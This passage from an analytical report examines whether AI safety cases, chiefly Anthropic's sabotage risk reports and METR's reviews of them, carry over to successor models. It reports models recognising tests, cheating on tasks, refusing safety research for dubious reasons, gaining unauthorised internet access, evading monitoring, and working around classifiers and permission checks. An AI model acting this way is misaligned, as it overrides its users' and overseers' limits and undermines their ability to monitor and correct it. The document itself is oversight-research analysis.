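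An internal measure of whether a model suspects a test would not rely on what the model says. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. At the best layer, the probes distinguished benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models tested. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it suspected a test, and the probe's score for a prompt was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned one. Neither measure is reliable enough to correct the scores in the example above, partly because the probe may respond to the style of benchmark questions rather than to suspicion.

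In the same study, supervised fine-tuning rotated the direction by about 44° and 34° in two Olmo models and made it easier to distinguish tests from conversations. Later stages of training rotated the direction by less than 4°. Such a probe might therefore still work after later updates if it was fitted after supervised fine-tuning, but one fitted to the base model would need to be replaced.

Developers can also try to change a model's suspicion directly by adding or subtracting the probe's direction while the model runs, which is called steering. Heidari and colleagues made models mention tests more often this way, but steering in the opposite direction did not consistently reduce these mentions, which were already rare. Strong steering also caused some models to give empty answers. Developers could use steering to test whether a successor behaves worse when it is less suspicious, but they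 must first show that steering works on that version.

### What each kind of evidence needs

The table compares the evidence for a successor whose weights have changed.

| Evidence | What must stay fixed | Cost of renewing it | Whether a failure is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test scores | The relation between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use | Usually low, but high for tests with human experts | A lower score is visible, but more frequent suspicion of tests may not be |
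| Readout by a probe | The direction that carries the property, and the scores that count as high | Moderate, because someone must label new examples and reset the threshold | Only if the developer checks the probe against labelled examples |
| Absence of a dangerous new feature | The meaning of existing features, and when they become active | High, because researchers must refit the tool and interpret what changed | Poorly rebuilt activations are visible, but a missed feature is not |
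| An unchanged component | The inputs it receives, and how later layers use its output | Low for comparing weights, high for tracing inputs and outputs | Not from comparing weights, though it may show up in behaviour |

### An argument that uses both kinds

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on models' internals and considers how to combine it with behavioural tests. For an updated model, each kind of evidence can offset a weakness in the other.

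Suppose a developer has shown that a coding assistant does not deliberately insert security flaws into its users' software. The developer then gives the assistant a short round of post-training. A combined argument that the claim still holds could proceed as follows:

1. Run both versions on the same coding tasks, and show that the rate of suspicious flaws has not risen by more than a margin set in advance.
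2. Compare how often each version suspects a test, using its written reasoning, direct questions and a probe. If the successor suspects tests more often, replace the suspected tasks with ones taken from real use and compare the versions again.
3. Check the old deception probe on the successor. Use ordinary tasks, tasks in which the model has instructions to hide a flaw, and copies of the successor trained to insert flaws. Reset the threshold, and fit a new probe if the old one has become less accurate.
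4. Compare the two versions' features. List new features related to security or deception, and any existing ones that are active more often.
5. Write new tasks that activate the features on this list, and see what the successor does.

The last step makes the internal evidence useful even when researchers can't interpret a feature with confidence. If a feature becomes active whenever code handles passwords, testers can write a hundred tasks involving passwords without first settling what the feature means. The behavioural tests can also catch a successor like DarkIdol, whose internals look intact.

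It is important to check that the probe still works after the update. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the update introduced a fault that never appears in tests. If the probe would detect such a fault 70% of the time and it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.3%. If there is also a 50% chance that the probe stopped working after the update, the chance of a fault falls only to about 0.65%. Testing the probe on copies of the updated model with planted faults can remove much of this doubt.

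If the probe raises an alarm but the successor passes the behavioural tests, the developer should not treat the test results as outweighing the alarm. The successor may have recognised the tests, or the probe may be giving false alarms on the new weights. The developer can fit a new probe and test the successor on the inputs that triggered the alarm, but the successor should not inherit the claim until the developer knows the cause.

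## A worked case: Anthropic's risk reports across successive models

Since 2025 Anthropic has argued for much the same safety claim across a series of models, so we can see what the later models inherited. The claim is about sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside a powerful organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that writes much of an AI company's code could hide a weakness in it for a future model to exploit. Anthropic argues that its models are bad at covert sabotage (an inability claim), that its safeguards would probably catch them (a control claim), and that they are unlikely to try (an alignment claim).

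### The 2025 pilot and Opus 4.1

In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) put the risk of sabotage at very low but not completely negligible. It based this estimate on three claims. Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

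Anthropic designed the pilot so that later models could rely on it. The pilot left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's public use, which a newly trained model would not have, and listed circumstances that would cast doubt on the argument. By these criteria, Opus 4.1 inherited the assessment, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Both had shown signs of recognising tests, which Anthropic took as a warning that models might soon be able to subvert its alignment assessments.

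METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the pilot covered Opus 4.1, based on information about the differences between the two models that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR considered the removal justified because competitors could have used the details, but nobody else can now check whether the difference was small.

METR had more doubts about the original claims. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 would need to reason in writing to hide its motives, and that monitors would notice. METR replied that a model could learn not to mention such motives, or to recognise a test, without any written reasoning. It still thought this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, and agreed that the risk was low.

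The review also uncovered a mistake about how much Opus 4's training had put pressure on its written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic first told METR that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it may not have been, and revised parts of the pilot. Without that follow-up, Opus 4.1 would have inherited a safety argument that relied on the first answer.

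### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

The next full report, from February 2026, covers Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes the differences from Opus 4.5 as moderate, and small enough to rule out a dramatic change in capabilities or style of reasoning. An appendix on continuity explains what the older models' record contributes:

1. When testers tried to get Opus 4.5 to scheme, it was poor at doing so subtly. Unless Opus 4.6 is much more capable, it probably could not deceive all of Anthropic's tests either.
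2. Earlier models had behaved in public use much as they had in testing. For example, Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code that merely satisfied a test had already appeared before release.
3. Anthropic used Opus 4.5 and earlier models to run and grade some of the tests, so their reliability affects how far it can trust the results.

The first two points, which concern an ability and the quality of the tests, do not depend on the two models having similar weights. The third creates a shared weakness, because a hidden fault in Opus 4.5 would undermine both the comparison and the grading. Anthropic relies mainly on dozens of hours of human review to guard against this.

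Anthropic itself reports a near-exception to the second point. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic's own tests had missed this, but the company learned of it before release.

To support the bridging premise, Anthropic needs a reason why the changes in training would not have produced dangerous goals. It gave Opus 4.5 the code for each of its reinforcement learning tasks and asked it to score, from 0 to 100, how strongly the task might encourage a model to seek power or reshape the world. No task scored above 18. METR learned that the check had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that people had done a basic review of those. It recommended using several different models for such checks, since one model might consistently miss the same problem.

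Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.6 did not exploit flaws in its tasks significantly more often than earlier models, despite a large increase in reinforcement learning. The exception was work in graphical interfaces, where over-eager behaviour increased moderately. This is the right kind of evidence for a bridging premise, but it covers only one increase in reinforcement learning and one type of fault.

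METR's own results, however, suggested that Opus 4.6 cheated more often than Opus 4.5. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did. The comparison is rough because the setup and the methods for detecting cheating differed. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably more than double Opus 4.5's rate. Cheating on a task is not evidence of a hidden plan, but the increase is a change in conduct between two models that Anthropic considered similar.

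METR also had preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring competently when its written reasoning was switched off, and inferred that Opus 4.6 probably could too. That inference is stronger than Anthropic's inference from Opus 4.5's failures at scheming, because a more capable successor can usually do what its predecessor could, but may succeed where its predecessor failed.

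### When the Opus 4.6 assessment stops applying

Anthropic warns that its assessment of Opus 4.6 "does not trivially extend to similar subsequent models", because alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning. It lists the claims on which the argument depends, with examples of events that would cast doubt on each, several of which include numbers. In the second row, an episode is one attempt at a training task.

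| What changes | What triggers doubt | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Broad use of any newly fine-tuned model, except a very small patch that used under 5% of the fine-tuning compute and that Anthropic has good reason to think will not substantially change relevant behaviour | The evaluated model under the patch |
| Scale of training | At least five times the reinforcement learning episodes, or a pretraining gain worth five times the compute | The previous covered model in significant use |
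| Reasoning ability | A gain worth at least three months of progress at the frontier in early 2025 | Opus 4.6 |
| Success at sabotage tests | A new method that cuts a model's failure rate to less than half of Opus 4.6's, if the gain seems genuine | Opus 4.6 |
| Ability to act covertly | A dramatic increase, such as a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena | A fixed score |
| Human oversight | Fewer than 25 technical staff with a meaningful view of what the model does, in a setting where it could commit sabotage | A fixed number |

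The assessment can still apply after a trigger. For a newly fine-tuned model, Anthropic suggests repeating some of the alignment and capability tests. If the results are similar to Opus 4.6's or less worrying, it expects the old assessment to cover the new model. When the new model comes from the same base model through similar training, Anthropic might repeat only the automated behaviour audit, a review of the training data and SHADE-Arena. Most successors would therefore have their behaviour re-tested and inherit the rest of the argument, while only small patches could inherit all of it.

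Anthropic does not explain how it chose the 5%, fivefold and three-month figures, which are the same as in the pilot even though the model and its predecessor had both changed. They are probably expert judgements, and some are easier to defend than others.

If fine-tuning the original model took 100 days, a patch could use nearly five days on the same computers. In the 2023 experiments, ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A limit on compute cannot prevent this, so the exemption depends almost entirely on the bridging premise, which is the "good reason" to expect no substantial change. The table has no guidance on what counts as a good reason.

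The exemption is also unclear about repeated patches. Read strictly, it applies only to a patch on a model that Anthropic has evaluated, so a second patch on top of an untested first one would not qualify. A looser reading would allow 20 successive patches that each use 4.9% of the original fine-tuning compute, for a total of 98%.

The fivefold limit on training compares each model only with the one before it, so increases can compound. Three successors in a row could each use four times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the previous model, and the third would then use 64 times as many as the model before the first. Each would still have to pass the partial tests. Anthropic could support the fivefold figure by showing how much alignment results changed across its past models after training increases of different sizes.

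The three-month limit uses a fixed reference, so small gains cannot accumulate unnoticed, but it needs an agreed measure of progress. thezvi describes an internal Anthropic model, called Model 2 in the August 2026 risk report. On a broad index of capabilities, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Whether such a model stays within the limit could depend on which measure the developer chooses.

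The limit based on failure rates is loose for a model that nearly always fails. If the reference model fails 96% of the time, a new model sets off the trigger only if it fails less than 48% of the time. The success rate could therefore rise from 4% to 52%, thirteen times as high, without setting it off. A limit on the success rate would be more useful. The separate SHADE-Arena trigger sets one at 60%, but that is a high score for a test of acting without being caught.

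Some of the conditions also changed between the two reports. In the pilot, any "new concerning findings" in a later alignment audit would have raised doubts, but in 2026 only "major" ones would. Anthropic also removed the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. METR called this omission a significant issue because the argument about sabotage at other developers would be much weaker if the condition didn't hold. METR mostly agreed that the risk would be low for other models covered by the table.

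Removing that condition affects the premise about the setting. Even if the model stayed the same, the opportunities for sabotage would grow if another AI company began using it for most of its research.

### Two lightly fine-tuned variants

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all the company's models, contains a more direct example of inheritance. It assesses two lightly fine-tuned variants of models that Anthropic had already tested. One is a version of Opus that rarely refuses requests, which Anthropic uses mainly for safety testing. The other is Claude Gov, a version of Sonnet 4.5 for classified government work.

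For both variants, Anthropic ran only the automated behaviour audit. It expected earlier evidence about capabilities, conduct during training and unspoken awareness of tests to remain much the same, and evidence about internal states to carry over less. It also thought it fairly unlikely that any tendency to scheme had undergone a dramatic but subtle change.

The audit showed why behaviour needed testing again. The low-refusal model became much more willing to cooperate when a system prompt described it as having already copied its own weights to an outside computer. Its scores for deception, self-preservation and intent to commit sabotage rose modestly. Claude Gov cooperated with misuse more often, including in some ways Anthropic had not intended, but its scores for deception and sabotage hardly changed.

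Anthropic found no specific reason for concern about sabotage by these models, partly because the increases stayed within the range seen in other recent models. But if each new variant slightly exceeds the previous maximum and then joins the comparison group, the acceptable range grows without anyone deciding to accept more risk. A fixed limit derived from the safety case would avoid this.

The restricted use of the low-refusal model is a better reason for confidence. Anthropic doesn't generally use it for everyday coding or give it the kind of opportunities for sabotage that its main models have. If it did, the inherited evidence about capabilities might still be valid, but the conclusion about risk would need a new argument.

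The same risk report also covers the danger that AI could automate research and greatly accelerate technical progress. METR was much less satisfied with this section. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported rating the risk as very low. A later model can therefore have a better basis for inheriting one conclusion from a report than another.

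### A jump in capability with Mythos Preview

Eight weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight for Claude Mythos Preview. It acknowledged that the jump in capability was larger than the jumps between its previous releases, but still thought that similarities in the parts of development most relevant to alignment provided some evidence against dangerous goals.

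Under the argument's premises, Anthropic had to rely less on experience with Opus 4.6 and more on direct evidence about Mythos Preview because the measured difference had grown. It carried out a new assessment that separately estimated whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would get past the safeguards.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview seemed to be its best-aligned model so far, but that the risk, though still very low, was higher than for earlier models. Mythos Preview was better at getting around restrictions, and people gave it more independence. Comparing alignment scores alone would have suggested that the risk had fallen.

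Anthropic also repeated the check on training tasks, this time using an early version of Mythos Preview as the grader. Again, no task scored above 18. The automated check failed on 0.3% of tasks, and people reviewed all of those, as well as every task that scored above 5. This is more thorough than the check for Opus 4.6. But a grader related to the model in training may share its blind spots, and the matching maximum of 18 does not show that the two graders applied the same standard.

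The April report replaces the table of triggers with a statement that Anthropic will probably redo its analysis for new training runs that could plausibly change the overall risk. This is more flexible than a list of numbers, several of which were hard to justify. But it leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement at a time when a new model may be waiting for release. An outsider with the data could check whether a model had used five times as many training episodes, but could not check a judgement that a change was not important enough to redo the analysis.

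### When new facts reach old models

In July 2026 Anthropic used a shorter argument for Claude Opus 5. It had already rated the alignment risk of Fable 5 as very low. It gave Opus 5 the same rating, reporting that the model was not more capable than Fable 5 overall, showed no new concerning alignment properties, and had no covert abilities that reduced confidence in the assessment.

Opus 5 also had strong results of its own, including the best scores of any Claude model on the automated behaviour audit. But the conclusion about overall risk depended partly on Fable 5's earlier rating, which soon changed.

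Anthropic published Opus 5's system card on 24 July. Six days later, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests with their usual safeguards deliberately switched off, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in another test, where testers had intentionally provided internet access.

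Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two configurations of the same model. Ten days after the Institute's disclosure, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. In three weeks, Opus 5's inherited rating had become less well supported, although Opus 5 had not changed. Even if the comparison with Fable 5 was accurate, it could have led to a rating that was too favourable.

The incidents also bear on how closely Anthropic watches its models. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and Anthropic noticed the three intrusions only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. That is only about one intrusion per 47,000 instances of access. But the continuity argument assumes that someone would notice the warning signs if a model had harmful goals, and here nobody noticed the intrusions themselves for some time.

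In the earlier example, a clean record cut the chance of harmful goals from 5% to about 0.5%, assuming a 90% chance that someone would notice them. If that chance was really 50%, the result is

(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

The remaining doubt is about five times as large for every model whose safety case relies on that record. These percentages are illustrative, and evaluations differ from ordinary use, where Anthropic may have better monitoring. Still, a discovery about monitoring can weaken many inherited claims at once.

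A safeguard can cause the same problem. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. In February it had rated this risk as very low but not negligible, and listed real-time classifiers among the protections. For Opus 5, it referred readers to its latest risk report to explain why such protections kept the risk low. A developer that finds such a gap has to trace every model that relied on the safeguard during those months, which requires the kind of records that change impact analysis uses.

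### The August argument and Mythos 5.1

The August 2026 report presents the misalignment argument as a chain of numbered claims. This should make inheritance easier, because a developer can update one claim and see which others depend on it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that Anthropic treated the other two threats, automated research and chemical and biological weapons, less formally.

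In thezvi's summary, Anthropic first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argues that known faults cause little expected harm, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and, with less confidence, that hidden misalignment limited to certain situations also causes little expected harm. Lastly, it argues that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm and that its list of threats is sufficient.

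Together, these claims supported a risk rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain about the argument. Adding this margin was sensible because the incidents gave Anthropic reason to trust its reasoning less, even though they did not prove any particular claim false.

thezvi accepts the rating but finds several of the supporting claims too confident. He especially doubts that Anthropic can rule out everything else by ruling out a list of specific threats. He also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could have requested an outside review of the August report, did not do so. METR's earlier reviews had found both factual mistakes and gaps in the reasoning, so this made it less likely that someone would catch such problems before later models relied on the new argument.

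The first successor to rely on the August argument was the model released on 1 September as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its system card updates the argument's claims rather than making the whole case again. Anthropic kept the rating at low and attributed the change from very low to the earlier incidents. Mythos 5.1 therefore received a worse rating than Mythos 5 had at its release, despite doing better on the behaviour audit. The rating depends on how well Anthropic understands its models as well as on how they behave.

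For most of the chain, the new evidence was fairly reassuring. Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance, openly malicious actions or long-term deception. It did find rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare cases in which it launched other agents with those checks disabled. These actions were aimed at finishing the user's task and occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, a rate that would still allow almost 1,000 cases in ten million responses.

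Anthropic had reported a rate of under 0.01% for similar behaviour in Opus 5 too. The two rates could still differ, since one could be 0.009% and the other 0.0009%. To support inheriting the safety case, Anthropic would need to publish the counts and show that its monitoring was equally good at catching these actions in both models.

The evidence for the first claim in the chain, that the model lacks strong covert capabilities, became weaker. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. thezvi reports that, by Anthropic's account, many of the later claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities. Weaker evidence for the first claim therefore affects the alignment tests, the record of past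 use and the safeguards, even when the conclusions about them stay the same.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers also reuse earlier assessments, though more narrowly in the cases described above. For o3-pro, OpenAI relied on o3's system card. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, it kept the outer safeguards and re-tested the part that had changed, which is closer to change impact analysis.

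Google DeepMind's 2025 warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro signalled that an inability claim for the current version could soon stop being valid. Anthropic's February table went further by listing in advance the changes that would call an assessment into question. Outsiders with the right information could therefore have checked whether the assessment still applied to a later model.
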